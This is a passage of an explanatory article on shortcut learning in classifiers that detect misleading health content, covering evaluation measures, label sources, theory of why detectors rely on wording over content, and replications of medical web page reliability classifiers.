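# Shortcut learning from surface cues in classifiers of misleading health content

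## Detectors of misleading health content and the meaning of a shortcut

A detector of misleading health content is a text classifier, software that labels a text as misleading or not, or a web page as reliable or not. Researchers have built detectors for medical web pages, social media posts about vaccines or cancer, and health texts written by a language model. Many of these detectors reach high test scores, but part of the score can come from the style that misleading texts happen to have in the training data. A detector that relies on style fails when a false claim is written like a true one.

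Two invented posts about measles show how a detector can be misled by style. The first is false but calmly written: "Daily supplementation with 2 g of vitamin C confers protection against measles equivalent to vaccination. Immunisation of supplemented children is therefore unnecessary." The second is true but excited: "WOW!!! Two quick jabs protect your kid against measles! Don't wait, book TODAY!" Suppose a detector has learned from a collection in which the false posts are full of capitals and exclamation marks and the true ones are soberly written posts from health agencies. It wrongly passes the vitamin C post, because the prose resembles an agency leaflet, and wrongly flags the vaccine post, because of its capitals and exclamation marks. The detector would still classify nearly all further posts from the same collection correctly, because an excited style and false claims occur together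 there.

### Training and scoring a detector

A developer starts with texts that people have labelled. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2025) describes an older design in which software turns each text into a list of numbers, often a "bag of words" that counts each word and ignores word order. A classifier such as logistic regression then learns a weight for every count. In the measles example, the count for "WOW" gets a large weight if the word mostly occurs in posts labelled "misleading". Newer designs replace the counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that words or passages with similar uses end up close together.

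Many detectors still follow the two-step method that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used in *BERT*. In pre-training, the model learns from about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text, taken from books and English Wikipedia, to predict a random 15% of the word pieces, most of them hidden. In fine-tuning, the developer adds one output layer and adjusts all the model's parameters on labelled examples. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters and represents each text as 768 numbers, so a detector with two labels needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights. Some teams leave BERT's own parameters unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, as Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Truth over Tricks*. Either way, the "misleading" label enters only through the labelled examples, and training rewards any feature of those examples that helps to predict it.

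To score the result, the developer runs the detector on held-out texts, which played no part in training, and counts four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a misleading text that the detector flags, and a false positive (FP) is a sound text that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a misleading text that it passes, and a true negative (TN) is a sound text that it passes. The usual measures follow from these counts:

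- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value and recall is called sensitivity. Accuracy alone can make a detector look better than it is when one label is rare. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) has a dataset of 950 WhatsApp messages about vaccines, of which roughly 30% are misinformation. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 70% on such data, but a recall of zero. On 100 messages with the same mix, a detector that flagged 25 messages and was right about 20 of them would have an accuracy of 85%, a precision of 80%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 0.73.

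None of these measures depends on why the detector flagged a text. Whether a test can help show the reason depends on where its texts come from. The normal practice is a same-source test, which uses held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. A shifted test uses data in which the link between cues and labels differs from that in training. The tone detector above would do very well on a same-source test but badly on a shifted test full of false claims written in a calm tone.

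### Page reliability, truth and machine authorship

Published detectors do one of three jobs, and people easily mix them up because the output looks the same.

Page reliability is a judgement on a whole web page. Martin (2011), in *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, asked annotators to rate medical pages for accuracy, balance, cited sources and conflicts of interest. Her examples of "probably unreliable" pages include patient testimonials and pages that plainly promote and sell a single treatment. If the excited vaccine post were a web page, an annotator following these rules could mark it down for its salesmanship without disputing what it claims about measles.

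Other detectors judge whether a post or claim is true, and their definitions of misinformation also vary. Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, count both honest mistakes and deliberate deception, because the author's intent is hard to tell without further information. The guidelines for Reddit posts in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) also include unverified claims. They label posts unrelated to health as "not misinformation", so if a collection contains many such posts, health vocabulary alone can partly predict the label. A related design supplies evidence with the claim. For example, SciFact, a dataset in the review by Sun and colleagues, pairs expert-written claims with scientific abstracts and labels whether the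 abstract supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it.

The remaining task is to detect misleading text written by a language model. The concern is how much of it a model can produce. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which a model produced 102 misleading blog posts, with fabricated references, in 65 minutes. This task differs from detecting machine authorship, because a clinic may use the same model to draft an accurate leaflet. An authorship detector would flag that leaflet and miss a false post written by a person.

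Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested this argument on general news. They had a language model add sentences to CNN articles and imagined a responsible user who keeps only the true sentences and a malicious one who keeps only the false ones. The classifier could detect a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy. When trained on examples of both to separate the false sentences from the true ones, it reached 71% accuracy. In a second experiment, they altered New York Times articles by adding and removing negations. With two such changes per article, accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing. Their explanation is that people's style tends to shift when they lie, whereas a language model writes true and false sentences in the same style. The models are old and the data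 are not medical, but the distinction between who wrote a text and whether it is true doesn't depend on either.

### Where the labels come from

Labels for all three jobs usually come from experts who apply a checklist or written guidelines, from fact-checkers' verdicts, or from the publisher's reputation.

Expert labels are the most direct, but experts often disagree. Martin had three people rate 100 pages from ten Google searches. The two who agreed best chose the same category for 51% of pages on her original five-way scale, and for 77% after she merged it into reliable, unreliable and unable to determine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.49 even on the merged scale. These two raters agreed less on unreliable pages (an F1 of 0.55), the ones a detector has to find, than on reliable pages (0.87). More recent efforts do somewhat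 better. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, four medical professionals reached a kappa of 0.65 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) after a pilot and a revision of the guidelines.

Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from the material itself. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined Reddit posts about cancer that two expert annotators had labelled differently. Often one annotator had read a post as asking about a false claim and the other as asserting it. They also disagreed on posts about personal experience or alternative treatments, and on cases where the evidence was unclear. If trained people agree on 77% of pages and a detector matches one person's labels on 95%, the detector may have learned that person's habits, or some regularity of the collection that has little to do with the medical judgement.

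Fact-checking websites provide many verdicts from professional fact-checkers, but, as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) points out, each site has its own rating scale. A researcher combining verdicts from several sites must decide whether "half true" or "missing context" counts as misleading, and that decision can change the labels of many texts.

Publisher reputation is the easiest source of labels to use. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, combine public lists of unreliable websites into one dataset of domain ratings, for online misinformation in general rather than health. They advise users to treat a rating as "one signal among many". A researcher who instead gives every article its website's rating is using source-level labels, which are based on who published a text, without any check of its claims. Researchers can label thousands of texts this way in an afternoon, but a correct article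 on a disreputable site gets the wrong label. Worse, features of a publisher's house style, such as the way it signs off its articles, then predict the label.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a property of wording or form, such as tone, vocabulary or length, that can change while the claim stays the same. A shortcut is a rule that a detector learns from such a cue. The rule predicts the label in the training data but fails when the cue no longer matches whether the claim is true.

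*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines this more formally. A correlation between a feature and the label is spurious, however strong, if the feature is not relevant to the task as people intend it. A shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a particular detector does not use. Some spurious correlations exist in the world at large. If sellers of fake cures really do write in sales language, a perfectly representative sample will contain that link. Others come from the sampling. For example, if a researcher takes every reliable text from one agency, the agency's standard footer will mark the reliable class.

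The relevant features depend on the task. Sales language is a surface cue for a detector of false claims, but it is partly legitimate evidence about page reliability in Martin's sense. A page classifier that relies on it may be doing the task its labels define, in which case the mistake is to present its output as a judgment of whether the page's claims are true.

Cues also differ in how easily an editor can separate them from the claim. Wan and colleagues study four: sentiment, style, topic, and perplexity, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. Sentiment, style and perplexity are wording cues, which an editor can change without changing the claim. Topic is not a surface cue in the strict sense, because changing a post's topic from vaccines to back pain would also change what it asserts, but a detector that flags everything about vaccines has still learned a shortcut.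 Source cues, such as a site's name or its stock phrases, fall in between, because an editor can delete the name but house style is harder to remove.

To test whether a detector relies on one of these cues, Wan and colleagues reverse the link between the cue and the label from training to test. For example, the training set might contain mostly negative-sounding misinformation and positive-sounding real news, and the test set the opposite. On Pheme, a general rumour collection, a detector built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 89.7% when trained on a random set of the same size and 31.0% when the sentiment link was reversed. A score that far below 50% means that the cue led the detector to the wrong answer. On AntiVax, a vaccine collection, the same reversal lowered the score much less, from 96.1% to 90.2%. One vaccine dataset is too little evidence to conclude that health data are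 less prone to this problem, but it shows that a cue can be present without dominating the detector's predictions.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which argued that many separate failures of neural networks were symptoms of one problem. Their examples include image classifiers that fail to recognize cows away from grass, and a pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital from marks on the X-ray and then used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Researchers had already studied such failures under other names, including dataset bias and covariate shift.

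### Ordinary error, overfitting and leakage

A detector may also make errors that don't come from a shortcut, such as missing a false claim because the drug's name never occurred in training or because an annotator made a mistake. These errors should be scattered, while errors from a shortcut follow the cue. For example, a detector that relies on excited language as a sign of falsehood will miss false claims written calmly and flag true claims written excitedly, but do well on everything else.

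Overfitting is a different failure from shortcut learning, and Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two by which tests a decision rule passes. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on new data from the same source but fails when the test data are shifted, while the intended rule passes both tests. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its performance collapsed when the shapes swapped corners because it had learned position instead of shape. Both features predicted the labels in the training data, so the data gave no indication of which one the researchers intended.

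Data leakage is harder to separate from a shortcut, partly because the term is broad. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and label that arises from the collection, sampling or preparation of the data. They list eight types and found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. The types include duplicates shared by training and test data, and test samples that do not represent the population of interest. They place the failure of pneumonia classifiers to carry over from one hospital to another in the second of these types, while Geirhos and colleagues use the same failure as a model case of a shortcut.

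For detectors, it is more useful to define leakage narrowly, as information from the test set reaching the detector during training. This happens easily with health rumours because they spread by copying. If the same forwarded message about vaccines appears in both the training and test sets, the detector can recognise it without having learned any general rule, good or bad. Removing the copies lowers the score to what the detector can achieve on new messages from the same source. It doesn't stop the detector from relying on exclamation marks, because the new messages will contain them too.

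## Theory: why training rewards wording over content

Ordinary training has a single goal, a low average error on the training texts. A rule about exclamation marks and a rule about measles count equally towards it if they predict the labels equally well. In symbols, training searches for the scoring function f that minimises

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)))

where xᵢ is the i-th of n texts, and yᵢ is +1 for the label "misleading" and −1 otherwise. The detector flags a text if the score f(xᵢ) is positive. The term inside the sum is the log-loss, which is near zero for a confident correct score and grows as a wrong score becomes more confident. Every text has the same weight, so a rule that fails only on a rare type of text costs little.

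### A worked example with 1,000 pages

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 medical pages, 500 of them unreliable. Annotators labeled the pages solely by whether the medical advice was sound. Sales wording ("order now", "risk-free trial") appears on 90% of the unreliable pages and 10% of the reliable ones. The detector can also compute a content signal, a rough estimate of whether the advice is sound, which matches the correct label on 80% of pages. Among pages with the same label, the two signals are independent.

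Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the signals. Half the pages are unreliable, so the log-odds that a page is unreliable start at zero. Sales wording is nine times as common on unreliable pages as on reliable ones, so its presence adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log-odds and its absence subtracts 2.20. The content signal points to "unreliable" on 80% of unreliable pages and 20% of reliable ones, a ratio of four, so it adds or subtracts ln 4 = 1.39. These weights minimise the average loss, and the learned weights approach them given enough training pages.

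When the signals conflict, the total is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 in favour of the wording, so the detector always follows the wording. The content signal changes only the detector's confidence, which is 97% when the signals agree and 69% when they conflict. Training still keeps the content signal because it lowers the average loss from 0.33 with wording alone to 0.25 with both. A developer who inspected the detector would find a sizeable weight on content and could easily conclude, wrongly, that content affects what the detector flags.

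| Label and wording | Pages | Correct with both signals | Correct with content alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, sales wording | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Unreliable, plain wording | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Reliable, sales wording | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Reliable, plain wording | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The detector's accuracy is 90%, ten points higher than that of a classifier using content alone, yet it gets every page in the two small groups wrong. Its overall accuracy is still high because those groups contain only 100 of the 1,000 pages. The calm vitamin C post and the excited vaccine post from the measles example would fall into these groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the combination of label and cue where a classifier does worst. It is 0% for the detector and 80% for content alone.

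Suppose the wording changes after training. If sales wording becomes equally common on both kinds of page, the detector's accuracy drops to 50%. If the link reverses, with sales wording on 10% of unreliable pages and 90% of reliable ones, accuracy drops to 10%. A detector that used only content would stay at 80% in both cases. The wording-based detector's accuracy equals the share of pages where wording matches the label, so once that share falls below 80%, the developer would do better to ignore wording.

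Content could still outweigh wording in this example if there were two content signals of the same quality, independent of each other given the label. When they agreed, their combined weight would be 2.77.

### Shortcuts when a perfect feature is available

In the worked example, the shortcut is the better evidence during training, but a classifier may rely on a shortcut even when the content signal is more accurate. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using artificial data in which one feature always gives the label and a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the perfect feature's, and another 298 features are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 samples got all of them right. Its accuracy was below 40% on a shifted test,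 where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It correctly classified about 90% of the test samples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% of the others.

Training favours the shortcut because of how it chooses among rules that all fit the data. With the log-loss, a linear classifier moves towards the max-margin rule, which keeps every sample as far as possible from the decision boundary for a given total size of the weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut fails on roughly 100 training samples, but the classifier can memorise those from their random noise, and the shortcut plus the memorised noise still needs smaller weights than the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens in such linear data when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the samples and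 both the shortcut's scale and the number of noise features are large enough. The result doesn't require more parameters than samples, and they saw the same pattern in neural networks.

A detector trained on health pages could use noise such as rare drug names or phone numbers to memorise the exceptions. Whether a perfect feature exists depends on the task. Some checklist items for page reliability, such as whether the page names its author, can be answered from the page alone. The page often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether its advice is medically correct, so most detectors of false claims are closer to the worked example.

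### Simplicity bias

Scale made the shortcut in that experiment attractive, but a network can also prefer a cue because the rule for using it is simple. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes simplicity bias as the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces the decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from it. A feature that needs one threshold is simple, while a feature whose values alternate between the two labels several times needs several thresholds and is complex.

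Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the examples, breaking its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex features were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test, although the same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed it. Unlike in the 1,000-page example, where training favors the better evidence, these networks relied on the less accurate feature.

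Counting the word "miracle" takes one threshold, whereas judging whether a treatment suits the patients a page addresses requires combining many words. Shah and colleagues found that neural networks can rely on simple features and ignore complex ones. They used synthetic data and composite images and only conjecture that the result holds more widely, so it may not apply directly to text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version for small networks and found similar behaviour on two real image datasets. The effect can also be weaker. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks still made some use of complex features when simple features predicted the label only for certain subgroups.

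A more recent proof concerns exclusive-or (XOR) patterns, in which two features determine the label only in combination. Such patterns are common in language. For example, "Vaccination prevents measles" and "Vitamin C does not prevent measles" are true, while "Vaccination does not prevent measles" and "Vitamin C prevents measles" are false. Neither "not" nor "vitamin C" predicts the label alone, because each occurs in one true and one false statement. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network that could learn either an XOR rule or a single feature that usually agreed with it, as an exclamation mark might in this example. The network learned the single feature first, and exponentially fast. It then classified most examples with a wide margin, so those examples contributed little to further learning, and the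 XOR rule stayed suppressed.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers the extreme case where the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks toward zero. Accuracy then tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to normally learn the XOR rule. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, like the 10% in the worked example, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule, although it also keeps the shortcut.

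More data might therefore help, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) work out when in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as compression, so the learner prefers the rule that needs the fewest bits in total. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits needed for each example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a content rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a wording rule but saves 0.1 bit per page. The content rule needs fewer bits in total after 5,000 / 0.1 = 50,000 pages. With still more data, a learner can also come to use complicated cues that are specific to its sources, which on health pages might be each publisher's house style. In their tests on altered images of handwritten digits, neural networks switched between features much as the theory predicted.

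Training favours content only if the content rule predicts the training labels better than the wording rule does. In the 1,000-page example it predicts them worse, so a classifier trained on a million pages from the same source would still rely on wording.

### Whether any single word should predict the label

The theory so far assumes we know which features are shortcuts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a very strict rule for language, under which every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, in which no single feature on its own carries information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. Their reason is that context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but a competent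 reader wouldn't decide from that word alone, since the sentence may be negated or sarcastic.

They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. For example, a collector might draw posts from a perfectly balanced source but discard a fraction r of the true posts that contain an exclamation mark. The share of false posts among the remaining posts with an exclamation mark is then 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0 the share is 50%, and with r = 8/9 it is 90%, matching the share of unreliable pages among those with sales wording in the worked example. The number of posts doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more in the same way cannot remove the bias.

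A larger collection makes small biases easier to detect. One test takes the share p̂ of a word's occurrences that carry a given label and compares it with 0.5 through z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where n is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 52% gives z = 0.4 for a word that occurs 100 times, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and z = 4 for a word that occurs 10,000 times. A three-label version of the test found very many words that predicted a label in SNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.

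Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that by this standard almost every word in almost every dataset is suspect. He uses a toy grammar in which each restaurant review has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment, reviewers must praise pizza and sushi equally often. They must also use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews ("wasn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones. Real reviewers don't write like that, and a larger grammar adds more such conditions.

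Eisenstein distinguishes correlations by whether changing the word would change the correct label. If pizza reviews happen to be mostly positive, "pizza" predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. This correlation is dangerous because the next group of reviewers may prefer sushi. "Delicious" also predicts the label, but replacing it with "greasy" usually changes the sentiment. This link breaks only if the word changes its meaning, and Eisenstein calls such correlations damaging only in those more extreme cases. In the measles posts, "WOW" is like "pizza" and "prevents" is like "delicious".

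A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. In the four measles statements, "not" has no correlation with truth, yet adding or deleting it flips the label every time. Balancing a dataset word by word therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector has learned how words affect a statement's truth. Eisenstein concludes that we need knowledge of the subject to tell which correlations are a threat. That seems right for health texts, because no statistic computed from the posts alone can show that exclamation marks are irrelevant to whether a claim about measles is true.

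### Counterfactual invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines what it means for a prediction to stay the same when a property that should not matter, such as tone, changes. Let Z be the tone, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with tone z and everything else the same. A detector f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all tones z and z′. Such a detector gives the calm and excited versions of a post the same score.

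Ordinary data cannot confirm that a classifier relies on wording rather than content, because each post exists in only one version. Researchers can write a second version and compare the classifier's outputs. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test if the change should not affect the label. Its counterpart, a sensitivity test, makes the smallest change that should flip the label. A classifier that gave every text the same score would pass every invariance test, so researchers need both kinds to conclude much.

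Veitch and colleagues also derived conditions that an invariant detector must meet on ordinary data, though meeting them does not guarantee invariance. Which condition applies depends on how the texts and labels were produced. If the label shapes the text, as when a researcher asks people to write false posts, the detector's scores must be independent of tone within each label. If annotators label existing texts, and a hidden common cause links tone to the labels, the scores must be independent of tone overall.

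A mismatched condition can penalise a detector that ignores wording, as the 1,000 pages show. A detector that uses content alone flags 80% of unreliable pages and 20% of reliable pages, whatever their wording, so it meets the condition of equal rates within each label. But overall it flags 370 of the 500 pages with sales wording (74%) and 130 of the 500 plain pages (26%), so a developer who insisted on equal overall rates would penalise it. In experiments with BERT on Amazon product reviews, a mismatched penalty of this kind made one model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

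### What a text alone cannot settle

A detector that used no shortcuts would still need medical knowledge. For example, "Antibiotics act against bacteria, not viruses" and "Antibiotics act against viruses, not bacteria" have the same words, length and tone, but only the first is true. A bag-of-words detector must give both sentences the same score, so it classifies exactly one correctly. A detector that uses word order can tell them apart, but without the medical fact it has no basis for choosing which is true. Its expected accuracy over many such pairs is 50%.

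Wan and colleagues give a non-health example, "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". They built two test collections of such claims by turning question-and-answer pairs into statements and distorting the answers. The near-chance result on news articles with added and removed negations, described earlier, fits the same argument. The limit applies only to a model that lacks the relevant fact. BERT may have learned the point about antibiotics in pre-training, and a system that retrieves evidence can look it up.

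Ordinary training data do little to fill the gap. Gardner and colleagues point out that a random sample rarely contains two texts that differ in a single feature. A learner that prefers simple rules can then fit the sample with a rule that ignores such small differences. The type of network may matter too. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when transformers such as BERT fit functions that react to small changes in long inputs, the solutions must be "sharp", meaning that a slight shift in the parameters spoils the fit. The paper adds that this result alone has no implications for real-world generalisation.

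### Is style legitimate evidence?

If text alone often cannot settle whether a claim is true, style may be some of the best evidence a detector has. In the 1,000-page example, discarding wording raises the number of errors from 100 to 200 as long as the original link between wording and label holds. Even Gardner and colleagues accept that a word like "amazing" is useful if the goal is accurate classification and not a test of language understanding. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that adding sentiment features improved earlier detectors. Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor can discard information that would be useful in every setting, because it drops anything that depends on Z, including parts of the text that also bear on the label. They leave the analyst to judge which links are spurious for a given use.

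Some features of style are also part of the claim. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. Double exclamation marks score low on both, so a detector should ignore them. Negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a detector has to use it together with its context. Health writing has many such words. Changing "may ease symptoms" to "is guaranteed to cure" makes the tone more confident and changes the claim. In the paper's experiments on general sentence pairs, removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

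Style is a poor basis for judging a claim because it doesn't make the claim true or false. Wan and colleagues make this point about positive and negative tone, and add that accurate posts on social platforms often use a subjective style to attract readers. Writers can also change their style easily. Anyone with a language model can ask it to make a false article more convincing, which removes the cue but leaves the claim false. The errors also affect particular people, such as a nurse who gets flagged for writing excitedly about vaccination because other people who write that way are often wrong.

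Much of this disagreement depends on what the detector is for. A detector of page reliability in Martin's sense can legitimately use sales wording. A tool that only chooses which pages a human should read first can also use style well, provided that someone keeps checking that style still predicts misleading content. The objections are stronger for a detector that labels claims false, because its most important targets are false posts that look trustworthy, and their authors control the wording.

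### Applying the theory to a real detector

To apply the worked example to a particular detector, developers need to know the strength of the cue, the quality of the content signal and the dependence between them. These results don't provide those numbers, and developers rarely know any of them. The detector that lost little accuracy when Wan and colleagues reversed the sentiment link in AntiVax must have used other signals, but these could be medical content or a different cue, such as topic.

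The proofs also concern simplified networks and data, and their predictions sometimes fail in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions whose output stays the same when the input changes slightly. The theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn a test function called FIRST, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

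The measured size of a shortcut effect also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues checked whether a model trained on general sentence pairs wrongly inferred that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. On pairs where one sentence did not follow from the other, the model was right 56.2% of the time in a purpose-built test set and 93.6% of the time on comparable pairs from its original collection. The purpose-built pairs also contained grammar that was rare in training, so the gap reflects both reliance on the shortcut and unfamiliarity with the grammar.

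## Studies of medical web page classifiers

A page's form can be legitimate evidence of its reliability, so whether a classifier that relies on form is using a shortcut depends on how the researchers collected the pages and what they asked annotators to judge.

### The 2012 detector and its replication

Sondhi, Vydiswaran and Zhai described an early detector of page reliability in *Reliability prediction of webpages in the medical domain* (2012). For *Reliability Prediction for Health-related Content* (2021), Fernández-Pichel, Losada and colleagues rebuilt the detector with their own code and the original pages.

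Sondhi and colleagues' collection has 180 reliable and 180 unreliable pages. They chose the reliable pages at random from websites certified by the Health on the Net Foundation (HON), a Swiss organisation whose code of conduct, the HONcode, sets eight principles for health sites. HON published no list of uncertified sites, so the team found the unreliable pages by searching the web for a disease name plus words such as "miracle cure" and picking 180 results by hand. They took the disease names from the reliable pages, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by topic alone. But these searches favour pages with miracle-cure language, and a false page that reads like a hospital leaflet would rarely turn up. The reliable pages are also labelled by source, because each label depends on the site's certificate.

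Sondhi and colleagues described each page by five groups of features:

- links: the numbers of internal, external and total links, and whether the page links to contact details and a privacy policy
- commercial features: the number of commercial links and the share of words that appear on a list of sales terms
- presentation: two measures based on blank lines, meant to capture a clear layout
- PageRank: Google's score for how important a page is, computed from the links that point to it
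- words: the frequency of every word, divided by the length of the page

From these features they trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier that uses the max-margin rule. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, a same-source test that splits the pages into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Because they most wanted to avoid passing an unreliable page, they used a weighted score:

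weighted accuracy = (λ × TP + TN) / (λ × (TP + FN) + TN + FP)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with λ = 3 each unreliable page counts three times. A detector that flagged every page in this balanced collection would score λ / (λ + 1), or 50% for λ = 1 and 75% for λ = 3. The table gives the scores for λ = 1.

| Features | Original | Replication | Replication with rescaled features |
|---|---|---|---|
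| Links | 60.8% | 70.5% | 74.4% |
| Links and commercial | 67.8% | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Words | 80.6% | 82.8% | 98.1% |
| All | 80.0% | 96.1% | 97.8% |

In the original study, words alone did about as well as all the features together. In the replication, adding links and commercial features to the words raised accuracy by 13 points. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found this surprising and could only suggest that differences in set-up explain it. They had no PageRank scores, because Google had withdrawn the service, and they had to write their own lists of privacy and contact phrases. Links did poorly without the words. For λ = 3, the replicated link detector scored 73.5%, less than flagging everything would have scored.

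Some of the word detector's success probably comes from style. Keeping stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "me", raised its score for λ = 3 from 80.3% to 88.5%. Most of these words say little about medicine, but their frequencies vary with how people write. (Stopword lists usually include "not" as well, which can reverse a claim.)

Rescaling every feature to the same average and spread then raised the word detector's accuracy from 82.8% to 98.1%. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues explain that rescaling gives more influence to uncommon and technical words. In a collection of 360 pages, uncommon words could include a site's name or stock phrases as well as medical terms. The replication does not describe any step to keep each site's pages together in either the training or the test part, so the detector may have recognised some sites.

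### Lower scores on other collections

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues trained and tested the detector separately on two further collections. One was Schwarz and Morris's set of 1,000 pages on health and other subjects, which one of the two researchers had rated for credibility. The replication used only 80 of these pages, five of them unreliable. The link detector had an accuracy of 93.75% on the 80 pages without finding any of the five. The best F1 for unreliable pages was 0.33, which means little with only five such pages.

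The other collection came from CLEF eHealth 2018, a shared task on health searches by the public. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the trustworthiness of its pages from 0 to 10. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues dropped pages rated 4 to 6, which left 13,486 pages, 73% of them reliable. The word detector's accuracy was 74.6%, barely better than the 73% from calling every page reliable, and its F1 for unreliable pages was 0.24. When they weighted missed unreliable pages three times as heavily in training, that F1 rose to 0.45, but the F1 for reliable pages fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

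They concluded that the new results support the original study because words, alone or with the other features, generally worked best. The results do support that ranking of features, but the same method that almost perfectly separated Sondhi's pages was close to useless on the CLEF pages at its default setting. The CLEF labels may be noisier because crowd workers supplied them, and the classes are unbalanced. The miracle-cure searches may also have made Sondhi's pages unusually easy to tell apart by their wording.

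Upadhyay, Pasi and Viviani (2021), in *Health Misinformation Detection in Web Content via Web2Vec*, found a similar gap on a more balanced collection from CLEF eHealth 2020, where 55% of 12,245 pages were non-credible. A simple classifier that counts words had an accuracy of 94.4% on Sondhi's pages and 64.9% on the CLEF pages. With embeddings from BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pre-training on biomedical articles, instead of word counts, accuracy was 94.1% and 70.7%. Medical pre-training therefore gave no advantage on Sondhi's pages, where word counts already gave high accuracy.

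### Page structure, grammar and design

The main detector in that paper adapts Web2Vec, a neural network for spotting phishing pages. The detector uses the page's text, the sequence of its HTML tags (the codes that structure a page) and the domain names in its links. With all three inputs and word embeddings trained on medical articles, it reached 98.8% on Sondhi's pages and 74.4% on the CLEF pages.

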